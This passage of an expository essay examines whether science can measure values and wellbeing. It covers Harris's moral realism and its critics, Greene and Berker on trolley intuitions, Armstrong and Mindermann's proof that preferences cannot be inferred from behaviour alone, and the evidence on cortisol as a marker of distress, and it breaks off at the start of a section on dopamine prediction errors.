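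In *Book review*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2010) objects that Harris assumes the value he claims to find. Blackford accepts that science can discover what increases wellbeing, but no experiment has shown that people ought to increase it. He imagines a woman, Alice, who cares more about her own family than about the wellbeing of everyone in the world. Harris might tell her that the morally right act is the one that maximises global wellbeing. But if "morally right" just means "maximises global wellbeing", she may already know that the act is morally right and still ask why she should do it.

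Harris replies that every science has to assume something. A physicist cannot prove to someone who does not care about evidence that evidence matters. Medicine assumes that health is worth having, even though health is hard to define. For example, a man who can jump only 30 inches is not ill, but a professional basketball player who used to jump 40 inches and now manages only 30 may well have something wrong with him. Nobody concludes from this that there are no medical facts. Harris thinks a science of morality needs only a similarly modest assumption, that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad.

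In 2013 Harris held a contest for the best short criticism of his book. The winning essay, by the philosophy teacher Ryan Born, appears in Harris's *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014). Born argued that Harris's comparisons of a science of morality to physics and to medicine both fail. Physicists can value evidence without knowing which theory it will favour, whereas Harris's assumptions settle the most basic questions of ethics before any research begins. Medicine must aim at health to make sense, but some serious moral theories hold that wellbeing is not the only thing that matters, and a science of morality would have to show that they are wrong.

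Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, answers that the rival theories tacitly rely on wellbeing too, since nobody would defend Kant's principles if following them reliably made everyone miserable. This is a good reason to think that wellbeing matters, but not that it is all that matters. Someone can believe that a promise to a dead friend carries some weight without believing that it would justify universal misery. Harris also claims that "You shouldn't lie" is just another way of saying that lying complicates people's lives and undermines trust. But if a nurse tells a dying man a comforting lie that nobody ever discovers, people can still disagree about whether she should have told it, even though it complicates no one's life.

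In replies to readers, Tyrrell_McAllister reads Harris more charitably, distinguishing a proof that would convince any rational being from an argument meant to persuade someone who already cares about suffering. A father who wants his daughter to be happy needs no proof that happiness is good, but a bodily signal might help him find out whether her new school is making her miserable. The physicist Sean Carroll, a critic of Harris, accepts that facts can inform moral choices in this way. In a post also called *The Moral Landscape*, Carroll (2011) writes that people can make moral mistakes because they misunderstand the world, so morality depends on science without being a part of it. But if the father cares most about his daughter's happiness and her mother cares most about her education, they may agree on every measurement and still disagree about the school.

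### Can the origin of a moral belief discredit it?

A more cautious use of science is to cast doubt on some of people's moral beliefs. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution is like the pill, because it gave people whichever moral beliefs helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

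The psychologist Joshua Greene applied this kind of reasoning to two dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may do so. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this is wrong. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. They proposed that fast emotional processes drive "deontological" judgements, such as that pushing the stranger is wrong even though it would save more lives, and that slower, more deliberate processes drive "consequentialist" judgements, which favour whatever has the best outcome. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that deontological intuitions deserve less trust.

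The philosopher Selim Berker doubts that the brain scans help to establish this. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference. (This is the moral premise.)
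3. So the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no real moral weight.

The second step is a moral premise, and no brain scan could support it. Berker points out that the argument is just as good without the word "emotional", because it depends on which features of a situation people respond to, not which part of the brain they use to respond. The argument is weaker without the moral premise. Dismissing deontological intuitions as unreliable because they are emotional requires a reason to think emotions are a poor guide to morality. Dismissing them because evolution produced them would also count against consequentialist reasoning, since evolution produced that capacity too.

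Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he described as work in progress, agrees that no moral conclusion follows from science alone, but holds that science can still help us reach one. Suppose research finds that the defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. Concluding that some of these decisions are unfair requires both this finding and the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant.

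Greene thinks the footbridge case is similar. He and his colleagues asked separate groups of people about four ways of sending the stranger to his death:

| How the stranger falls | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| **Someone pushes him by hand** | 31% |
| **Someone pushes him with a pole** | 33% |
| **Someone beside him opens a trapdoor with a switch** | 59% |
| **Someone elsewhere opens the trapdoor with a switch** | 63% |

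Approval nearly doubled when the killer used a switch instead of pushing, while distance and bodily contact made little difference. On reflection, hardly anyone would say it matters morally whether the killer uses a pole or a trapdoor, so Greene concludes that judgements about these cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

This is a poor defence of neuroscience, though a good one of science more generally, because the percentages come from asking people questions. Greene accepts that brain data are not essential to his argument, but he uses them indirectly, to support his theory that the two kinds of judgement come from different processes. He needs that theory to claim that consequentialist judgements do not have the same fault. Berker replies that consequentialist judgements may have other faults. A deontologist could say that counting lives ignores something important, such as the stranger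 being a separate person with a life of his own. Whether this is a fault is the moral question the two sides were already debating before brain scans were used.

The figures also leave much of the intuition intact. About four in ten people did not approve of killing the stranger even when nobody had to push him, so they cannot be objecting only to the pushing. Greene himself would conclude only that the results cast doubt on deontological judgements.

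Greene has since argued that people should rely more on deliberate reasoning than on automatic emotion when they face unfamiliar problems. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale questions what counts as unfamiliar. The question is reasonable because a dilemma about a modern trolley can still involve a very old kind of act, such as pushing someone to his death.

Berker allows that brain evidence can provide hints. He imagines that the brain region active when people commit a certain logical fallacy is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. It would be absurd to doubt the judgement because of this overlap, but a philosopher might check whether the judgement rests on the same fallacy, and if it did, that would be a reason to doubt it. The scan would be like a friend's suggestion to try a particular theorem in a proof, which may save a mathematician weeks of work but is not part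 of the proof. Hormones could provide hints in the same way. If the same hormone rose in panic and in moral outrage, someone outraged by an injustice might ask whether she was just frightened, but she would have to answer by thinking about the injustice.

### The cake lover and the cake hater

None of this seems to prevent anyone from finding out what a person in fact values. Machine learning researchers have tried to do so by building programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that neither a program nor a person can infer those goals from behaviour alone.

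Suppose a man eats cake whenever he can choose between cake and fruit. The obvious explanation is that he loves cake and is good at getting what he wants, but he would make the same choices if he hated cake and was so bad at making decisions that he always picked the option he liked least.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. A reward function, *R*, gives a score to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person values. A planner, *p*, turns those scores into actions, and so represents how well or badly the person pursues what he values. Together they produce his policy, *π*, which is what he would do in every possible situation:

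*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer can see only the policy. Many combinations of values and planners produce the same one:

| What he values | How he decides | What he eats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cake scores +1, fruit −1** | Picks the highest score | Cake |
| **Cake scores −1, fruit +1** | Picks the lowest score | Cake |
| **Everything scores 0** | Eats cake whatever the scores are | Cake |
| **Whatever he in fact does scores 1, anything else 0** | Picks the highest score | Cake |

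Applied to his whole life rather than a single choice, the last row means that he values everything he does, including accidents such as tripping over the cat. The third row leads directly to the proof. For any set of values, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the man's actual behaviour, so his behaviour cannot rule out any values. Watching him for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

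This matters to anyone who wants to help him. If his host serves cake, he gets the best outcome if he loves cake, but one 2 points worse than he could have had if he hates it. Serving fruit reverses these results. Tossing a coin gives him an average score of 0 either way, which is 1 point below the best. That is half the largest possible loss, and the host cannot guarantee a smaller one without assuming something about the guest. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a helper does, the person might have values for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

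### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The cake hater sounds contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. This principle, called Occam's razor, normally solves problems of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but if the points lie along a straight line, it is sensible to draw the line.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the principle exact by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that describes each combination of values and planner. The cake hater turns out to be about as simple as the cake lover. Starting from the cake lover, one reverses the sign of every score and makes the planner pick the lowest score instead of the highest. The two changes cancel out, and neither adds much to the program. Writing −*p* for the reversed planner:

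(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

Simplicity counts against the hypothesis that a man makes good decisions about everything except cake, because the program describing him would have to include the exception. The remaining rival hypothesis is that he hates everything he pursues, including his friends and his own bed. The fact that he pays for cake and tells everyone how much he loves it doesn't refute this hypothesis, because if it is true, he is as bad at spending money and choosing his words as he is at choosing dessert.

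The true explanation of a person's behaviour may be more complicated than some absurd ones. Real people have many irregular biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a person's values and how they act on them would have to include every such bias and identify it as a mistake, whereas an account on which the person values nothing would need only a description of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that empty accounts like this are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They have no proof that the correct account is more complicated, but they point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple one.

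The result is also a problem for Wentworth and Lorell, who look for values in the shortest description of a person's reward signals. Reversing every sign would give an equally short description, so they have to assume that a positive signal marks something the person values.

People are confident that the man likes cake because they assume that others are not systematically terrible at getting what they want, and no amount of watching him eat could establish that assumption. In more realistic cases, different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the woman who gave up smoking accepts eight of the next ten cigarettes that colleagues offer her. One common method is based on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more but make random mistakes. In its standard form, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference between their values.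 Her odds of accepting are 4 to 1, which implies that she values accepting about 1.4 units (ln 4) more than refusing. Someone who assumes that craving overpowers her judgement could conclude from the same ten choices that she values refusing but usually fails to do it. Under the standard method, more lapses would count as stronger evidence that she values accepting more, even if each lapse was a mistake.

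Armstrong and Mindermann describe the weaker form of their result, which does not involve simplicity, as an instance of Hume's gap. The comparison is helpful but not exact, since Hume was concerned with what ought to be, whereas whether the woman values quitting is a fact about her. Still, inferring either one requires a premise that observation does not supply. Here that premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, is about what counts as a mistake.

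### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to consider whether examining the man's brain, rather than watching him eat, would solve the problem. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice decides to stay in the game and compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has inferred from his confidence that he will. She makes the same decision in both cases but reaches it by different steps. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate its chances of winning, and whether it stayed in when those chances were high or low.

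A brain, unlike some programs, has no labels such as "chance of winning". Researchers could record every nerve cell in Alice's brain and still have to work out which activity represents her chance of winning and whether she is trying to raise or lower it.

Armstrong has since distinguished three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge is knowing what someone would do in any situation. White-box knowledge is knowing the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge includes knowing which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and scanning the brain could show which of them a person has, but the parts of that mechanism can still be labelled in many ways. One could swap the labels "belief" and "preference", or treat nearly the whole brain as the part that selects actions and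 leave almost nothing to be a preference. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but not for deciding how to label its parts.

Bodily signals are mostly unlabelled in this sense. Suppose a certain brain signal rises whenever the man tastes cake. If it represents how much he likes what he is eating, he likes cake. If it represents how bad the food is, and his brain is built to seek out bad food, he hates cake. Both explanations fit his words and choices, so calibrating the signal against them, as researchers naturally would, cannot show which is right. Armstrong counts the idea that red faces and shouting indicate anger among the assumptions an observer would have to add. It is an extremely safe assumption, but no one could derive it from recordings of face colour alone.

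One reader objected that preferences are not just labels, because they make behaviour easier to describe. In ice hockey, the teams swap ends after the first period. Someone who knows that each team wants to get the puck into the other's net can describe the change in a few words. Someone who didn't think of the teams as wanting anything would have to describe every player's movements again. This is a good argument against the view that the players want nothing, because their goals help explain what they do. It does not rule out the possibility that both teams are trying to lose and are very bad at it, because the change could be described just as briefly in terms of those reversed goals. Armstrong replied that a division which makes behaviour easy to describe may not be the one that picks out preferences, and that researchers should investigate whether it is.

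### Assumptions that everyone shares

People work out what others want. They recognise that a friend has ordered the wrong dish by accident, or that a child who shouts "I hate you" does not mean it, and they often agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, would allow an observer to infer the rest.

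One such assumption might be that people usually get closer to what they want when they have time to think and are not under pressure. This rules out the man who hates everything he pursues, since time to think would lead him away from cake. It also makes further observations of the smoker informative. Suppose that she accepts eight cigarettes out of ten at the end of a shift, but asks her colleagues on nine mornings out of ten not to offer her any. Her morning requests now count for more than the cigarettes she accepts after work, and the best explanation is that she values quitting. A bodily signal could support this explanation, for instance by showing that her craving is strongest just when she gives in. The signal is useful because someone has already assumed that strong craving can lead people to act against their values.

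How far this approach can go depends on how much people agree. Armstrong has described an optimistic possibility, in which a few assumptions would be enough to separate a person's preferences from her beliefs and biases, and a pessimistic one, in which they are so entangled that even many examples would not be enough. Some evidence supports the pessimistic possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say they value. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

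Disagreements like these matter less for cake than for a man who gives up a well-paid job to look after his mother and is exhausted and often unhappy. His sister may think he is doing what he values most, while his wife thinks guilt has clouded his judgement. Measuring his cortisol would not settle their disagreement, because his sister could see the strain as something he is willing to accept, and his wife could see it as a sign that he has made a mistake.

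## Whether cortisol tracks distress and wellbeing

The sister and the wife disagree about what the man values, but both might expect a cortisol test to show at least how distressed he is. Researchers have often tested this by comparing people's cortisol with their reported stress, moods and life satisfaction. The results depend heavily on the situation. People's cortisol usually rises when strangers judge them in a laboratory, but over a year of ordinary life it seems to have little or nothing to do with how happy they are.

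### How the brain controls cortisol

The brain first appraises a possible threat. According to OpenStax's *What is stress*, a textbook section, this involves the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and other circuits, and the response depends partly on whether the person expected the threat and can control it. If the brain treats the situation as threatening, a chain of hormones follows:

1. The hypothalamus releases corticotropin-releasing hormone.
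2. This makes the pituitary gland, just below it, release adrenocorticotropic hormone into the blood.
3. That hormone makes the outer layer of the adrenal glands release cortisol, which raises blood sugar.
4. Cortisol acts back on the hypothalamus and pituitary, which then release less of their own hormones, so the cortisol level falls again.

Cortisol starts to rise within minutes of a stressor and peaks after 20 to 40 minutes, according to *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life* (Weber, Angerer and Apolinário-Hagen, 2022). A saliva sample taken in the middle of a quarrel may therefore reflect how calm the person was half an hour earlier.

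The same chain runs on days without any threat, producing cortisol's rise after waking and its fall towards bedtime. Many other things also affect the level, so good experiments take precautions against them. For a study of social stress, Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal stress assessment*, tested people only in the afternoon, at least three hours after waking. Participants had to avoid food and hard exercise for an hour beforehand and alcohol for a day. Everyone drank grape juice on arrival to even out their blood sugar. The researchers excluded women who used hormonal contraceptives and anyone on prescription medicines. Even with these precautions, people who did the task standing had higher cortisol than people who did it sitting.

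Hair cortisol also varies with factors other than distress. Frequent washing and oral contraceptives are associated with lower levels, sunlight may reduce them, and endurance athletes often have higher levels, according to Morf, Kernwein and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic value of activity patterns and stress measures for persistent pain*.

Pregnancy changes how the body regulates cortisol. The placenta makes its own corticotropin-releasing hormone, and cortisol stimulates this production instead of suppressing it, so cortisol can reach seven times its usual level. *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy* (Celestin, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that put pregnant women through a stressful task, and only 13 reported a significant cortisol response. A pregnant woman may therefore be very upset even if her cortisol stays flat.

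### Pleasant events raise it too

Animal research gives another reason for caution about treating cortisol as a measure of distress. In *The acute glucocorticoid stress response*, Buwalda, Koolhaas and colleagues (2012) found that sex and defeat by another rat produced similar responses in corticosterone, the rat's counterpart of cortisol.

In *Stress revisited*, Koolhaas and colleagues (2011) reviewed the literature and found that rewarding events can raise stress hormones as much as unpleasant ones. The size of the response seems to reflect how much energy the body needs for what it is doing. They would reserve the word "stress" for demands that exceed an animal's capacity to cope, especially ones it cannot predict or control, rather than use it for everything from a mild challenge to a severe ordeal. They suggest that a slow return to normal afterwards is one sign of such a demand.

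If people respond as rats do, cortisol levels could be similar after a first date and after a humiliation. By Bayes' rule, the more often pleasant events raise cortisol, the weaker a rise is as evidence of distress. A researcher might learn more from how long cortisol stays high than from how high it goes, but measuring the duration takes several samples over an hour or more.

### In front of a stern panel

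The best evidence that cortisol tracks distress comes from the Trier Social Stress Test. A person spends five minutes preparing a speech, five minutes giving it to an unfriendly panel, and five minutes doing mental arithmetic aloud. This raises cortisol in saliva by more than 2.5 nanomoles per litre in most people, according to *Is the Mannheim Multicomponent Stress Test a viable alternative* (Kashi, Hunter and colleagues, 2024).

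Ringgold and colleagues used the test to separate the effect of being judged from the effect of performing. They had 105 healthy young adults face a stern panel on one day and a warm one on another. Participants counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17 for the stern panel, and added 10 and 20 in turn for the warm one, which corrected any mistakes kindly. Cortisol rose much more with the stern panel. Participants spoke for about the same time on both days, so the difference probably came from the harder sums and the panel's sternness.

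This is a difference between averages, so it does not show that the people whose cortisol rose most were the most upset. The table shows how closely the cortisol rise in front of the stern panel matched changes in what people reported. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the larger rise in cortisol also reported the larger increase, assuming that both quantities follow bell curves.

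| What people reported | Correlation with cortisol rise | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking about themselves** | 0.34 | 61% |
| **Worry, such as about what others think** | 0.28 | 59% |
| **All scales combined** | 0.26 | 58% |
| **Distress, such as feeling irritated** | 0.08 | 53% |
| **Negative feelings, such as sadness** | 0.01 | 50% |

Cortisol did somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance for self-conscious worry, and hardly any better for distress or sadness. With only about 90 usable cortisol records, the order of the rows could be partly due to chance, but it makes sense if cortisol responds to the threat of being judged rather than to feeling bad in general. Heart rate correlated more strongly with cortisol (0.53 to 0.56) than any of the reports did.

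Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 49 studies of the Trier test and found significant correlations between cortisol and reported emotional stress in only about a quarter of them. The rest could have missed a weak relationship if their samples were small. For example, if the true correlation were 0.26 everywhere and each study tested 30 people, only about 28% of the studies would find a significant correlation. If there were no relationship at all, about 5% would find one by chance, or somewhat more if each study tried several measures. The review's results therefore fit a weak relationship at least as well as they fit none.

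The timing of measurements may hide part of the link between cortisol and distress. People feel most stressed during a stressful task, and their cortisol peaks after it, but many studies ask how stressed they feel only before and after the task. Ringgold and colleagues recommend also asking during the task, although the interruptions might change how stressful it is.

### On an ordinary day

Facing a hostile panel is unusual, so researchers have also measured cortisol in saliva that people collect during their daily lives. In *Interactions of momentary thought content and subjective stress predict cortisol fluctuations*, Linz, Singer and Engert (2018) collected five samples a day for two days from 289 healthy adults. With four of each day's samples, participants recorded their mood, their thoughts and whether anything stressful had happened.

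Time of day accounted for 67% of the variance in cortisol that the researchers' statistical model explained. Some of the explained variance came from unmeasured differences between people and between days. Of the variance explained by measured factors, time of day accounted for 77%, sex and hour of waking for 15%, feelings for 1.7% and the content of thoughts for 1.1%.

These percentages may understate the importance of feelings, because a researcher who knows when someone gave a saliva sample can allow for cortisol's normal decline over the day. But the link with feelings was also small in absolute terms. When nothing stressful had happened, feeling one point better on the mood scale went with cortisol about 4% lower. Men's cortisol was about 15% higher than women's, a difference equal to three or four points on the mood scale.

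Mood also had no clear relationship with cortisol when people reported something stressful, which is when a link would have been most useful. They reported stress with about a fifth of their samples. Negative thoughts and thoughts about the future did go with higher cortisol at those times. Linz and colleagues suggest that the extra cortisol may help people prepare for what is coming, in which case it could be a sign of coping.

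Weber and colleagues also found mixed results in their review of 104 daily-life studies of stress and the body. Twenty-five studies tested for a direct link between stress and cortisol, and 11 found that cortisol was higher when people were under stress. Links with blood pressure and heart rate were about as common, appearing in 44 to 53% of the studies that tested for them. As with the laboratory studies, counting significant results can make a weak link look like no link. Weber and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found people's cortisol was slightly higher when they felt worse.

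### Over a year

Hair accumulates cortisol over months, so the time of day when a sample is taken doesn't matter. If cortisol measured welfare, hair would be a good sample to use, because how well someone's life is going matters more than how she felt at one moment.

Lawes and Eid (2024), in *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health*, studied 726 German workers who had registered as jobseekers because they expected to lose their jobs. The participants cut their own hair samples every three months for a year, up to five times. One day a month, an app asked them at six random moments how happy they felt. Monthly questionnaires covered life satisfaction and six other aspects of wellbeing, including sense of purpose, self-acceptance and good relationships. The study did not collect hair from anyone who reported taking cortisone-based medicine.

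Hair cortisol was related to almost none of the eight measures of wellbeing. Correlations between people's stable levels of wellbeing and of cortisol ran from −0.08 to 0.10. People who were happier than usual in a given three months did not tend to have less cortisol than usual, and a change in wellbeing did not predict a later change in cortisol, or the reverse. There were two exceptions, both in smaller groups. Life satisfaction had a correlation of −0.16 with cortisol among people recruited during the COVID-19 pandemic, and sense of purpose had one of −0.18 among the 224 people who stayed in work throughout. Both correlations are in the expected direction but weak, and neither appeared in the full sample.

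Participants' self-rated health did correlate with their happiness (0.57) and life satisfaction (0.66), so the wellbeing scores were not just noise. Part of each correlation probably comes from using self-reports for both measures, since a person who answers everything cheerfully will seem both healthy and happy.

Errors in measurement weaken any correlation, but they cannot explain a result this close to zero. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

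observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Morf and colleagues cite a figure of 0.73 for hair cortisol. Suppose the true correlation with happiness were −0.5 and the reliability of the happiness reports only 0.5. Lawes and Eid should then have observed about −0.5 × √(0.73 × 0.5) ≈ −0.30. Their 90% confidence interval for happiness ran from −0.04 to 0.13, and none of their other intervals for the full sample reached as low as −0.17.

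Lawes and Eid suggest that cortisol responds mainly to situations that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or likely to expose a person to judgement, whereas happiness depends on many other things. A lonely widower with a fixed routine could be miserable for years without facing such a situation.

Hair cortisol tracks self-reported stress little better than it tracks self-reported happiness. Morf and colleagues compared hair cortisol and cortisone, a closely related hormone, with three stress scales in about 105 people who had recently developed neck pain. The twelve correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.23. Only the highest was statistically significant, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result 46% of the time even if no true relationship existed. The participants were mostly young and very active, and had low cortisol, so a link might still exist in people under severe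 strain.

### A positive result and a negative one

Zierhut, Koop and colleagues (2026) found a stronger match between cortisol and stress in *Changes of psychological and biological stress parameters in individuals with schizophrenia*. They measured cortisol in 22 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders before and after each of four weekly mindfulness sessions. Cortisol had a correlation of 0.40 with general stress and 0.37 with distress about symptoms. Both stress and cortisol fell during the sessions.

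The fall in both stress and cortisol can account for only a small part of the correlation between them. The standardised effects of the session were −0.38 on stress and −0.25 on cortisol, and multiplying them gives a correlation of about 0.09. The fall in cortisol may also reflect the time of day, because cortisol normally declines in the early afternoon, when the sessions took place, and no comparison group gave samples at the same times.

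The more serious problem is that the samples came from only 22 people. The published 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.53 is about as narrow as one would expect from 140 people, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated samples from the same patient as independent. A patient who was always tense and always had high cortisol could then have counted up to eight times. If each patient had counted once, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.70. Repeated samples do add some information, so the true uncertainty lies between the two. The result is encouraging for cortisol, but the correlation could easily shrink in a larger study.

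A trial of a stress-management programme called Nuevo Amanecer produced a correlation in the opposite direction. Samayoa, Santana-Ufret and colleagues (2022), in *Cortisol levels in rural Latina breast cancer survivors*, analysed samples from 76 women in rural California and expected women with more distress to have more cortisol. Their text reports no significant correlations between cortisol and distress. Their table of results, however, gives clearly negative ones for total cortisol over the day:

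| What the women reported | Correlation with total daily cortisol | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Stress** | −0.22 | 0.005 |
| **Anxiety** | −0.23 | 0.003 |
| **Depression** | −0.22 | 0.004 |
| **Distress about health** | −0.21 | 0.006 |

All four are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the women who reported more distress had less cortisol. The text and the table contradict each other.

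Repeated samples may also explain the low p-value here. Each woman could contribute up to three days of saliva, and a correlation of −0.22 needs about 160 independent observations to reach a p-value of 0.005. With 76, the p-value would be about 0.06, just short of significance. A note to the table reports similar correlations from a model that allowed for repeated samples, but not whether the p-values changed. The four rows are also close to a single finding, because women who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the others.

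Medication could also explain the negative correlation. About a fifth of the women used steroid medicines, which can suppress the body's own cortisol, and more than half were on hormone-related cancer treatment. Sicker women may have taken more of these medicines and also been more distressed. The other cortisol measures, including hair cortisol, showed no clear relationship with distress.

### Is the hormone wrong, or the person?

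When cortisol and self-report disagree, either could be wrong. Which one to trust matters most when they point in opposite directions, as they did in *Psychoneuroendocrine stress response in female and male youth with major depressive disorder* (Bernhard, Fann and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 103 adolescents with depression and 72 without took the Trier test. On a scale from 0 to 10, the depressed group rated their stress at 3.0 before the test and the other group rated theirs at 0.9. The depressed group's ratings also rose more during the test. Their cortisol started at about the same level as the other group's but rose less. Someone who trusted cortisol would conclude that the depressed adolescents had found the test less stressful.

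They may have overstated their stress, since depression can make people judge everything more bleakly. Other people may not notice their stress, or may understate it, which questionnaire studies have to allow for. MacCormack and colleagues point out that studies of emotion and physiology rarely consider how well each person senses what is happening in their body. If some people sense this poorly, their reports could be inaccurate even when they are trying to be honest.

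The adolescents' cortisol response may also have changed. Weber and colleagues describe how chronic stress can blunt the response to further stress. Testosterone and oxytocin responses were also blunted in the depressed group, which fits a general change in how their bodies react. About 70% of them were taking antidepressants, which might have contributed. If long-term distress does dampen cortisol, the people who most need help could have readings that suggest the least distress.

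Both measures could be accurate. Ringgold and colleagues cite a study in which larger cortisol responses were associated with less negative feeling, and some experiments suggest that taking cortisol before a stressful task makes people feel less bad during it. If the hormone helps people cope, a large response may make a person feel calmer.

For mood and wellbeing in general, the evidence mainly suggests that cortisol is a weaker measure than self-report. Poor self-reports would not explain why sex raises stress hormones in rats, or why standing up raises cortisol in people. Ringgold and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison of the two measures, because one panel was meant to be stressful. The difference between the panels accounted for about 42% of the variation in how much people's reported stress changed, but only 16% of the variation in their cortisol rises. The first figure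 may be inflated, because participants could probably guess which panel was supposed to upset them. Even so, these results give little support to the claim that cortisol detects distress that people fail to report.

Correlating cortisol with self-reports in yet more people would not settle which is at fault, because a low correlation looks the same either way. Researchers need experiments in which the two explanations predict different results:

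| Experiment | If cortisol is the poor measure | If self-report is the poor measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare an exciting task with a frightening one that takes equal effort** | Cortisol rises about as much in both | Cortisol rises more in the frightening task, even in people who report no difference |
| **Have some people rate their stress anonymously and others in front of their employer** | Ratings match cortisol poorly in both groups | Anonymous ratings match cortisol better |
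| **Let people pay to end a task early** | Reported stress predicts better who pays | Cortisol predicts better who pays |

The exciting task would extend the comparison between mating and defeat to humans, and it could provide the strongest evidence against using cortisol to measure distress. Its weakness is that the researchers must decide in advance which task is unpleasant, which they would normally do by asking people. They could choose tasks that nearly everyone agrees are pleasant or unpleasant, such as playing a favourite sport and being shouted at while exercising just as hard.

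Anonymity removes only the wish to make a good impression, so it would not help people who fail to notice their own stress. Paying to leave provides a third measure, besides hormones and ratings. But a determined person may stay in a task she hates, as the woman who gave up smoking stayed off cigarettes, and then the payment would reflect what she was willing to put up with rather than how she felt. Researchers could reduce this problem by making only the payment depend on finishing.

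For depression, the most informative study would follow the same adolescents as they recovered. If their cortisol responses grew towards those of the healthy group as they slept better, went back to school and saw more of their friends, their earlier small responses would have been a sign of illness, and the adolescents would have been right about how stressed they were.

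## Whether dopamine signals what people enjoy or endorse

Most neuroscientists who study pleasure no longer accept the popular description of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. If that description were accurate, a good dopamine recording would come close to the hedonimeter that Edgeworth imagined. These researchers instead think that many dopamine neurons signal how much better or worse things turn out than expected, and that dopamine makes people and animals pursue rewards whether or not they enjoy them.

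### The reward prediction error

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The idea comes from research on how animals learn. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue reliably led them to expect an outcome, then presented a second cue with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome always followed it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that this effect, called blocking, helped persuade researchers that animals learn when events violate their predictions, and that two events occurring close together is not enough.

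In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this principle into a method that lets a machine update its predictions from moment to moment. The error at each moment is

error = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that arrives, *V*(now) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, and *V*(next) is the value of the one it is entering. A situation's value is the total reward the animal expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much less.

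Suppose that a monkey sees a light and receives juice worth 10 a moment later, and that *γ* is 0.9. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects nothing before the light appears. It also expects nothing more after the juice.

| | Value of the light | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before learning** | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 |
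| **After learning** | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| **After learning, with the juice withheld** | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The change from the first row to the second is gradual. Each error at the time of the juice changes the light's value by a fraction of that error, and this fraction is called the learning rate. If the rate is 0.1, the first juice raises the light's value from 0 to 1, the second raises it to 1.9, and after 22 trials the juice produces an error of less than 1.

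### What dopamine neurons do

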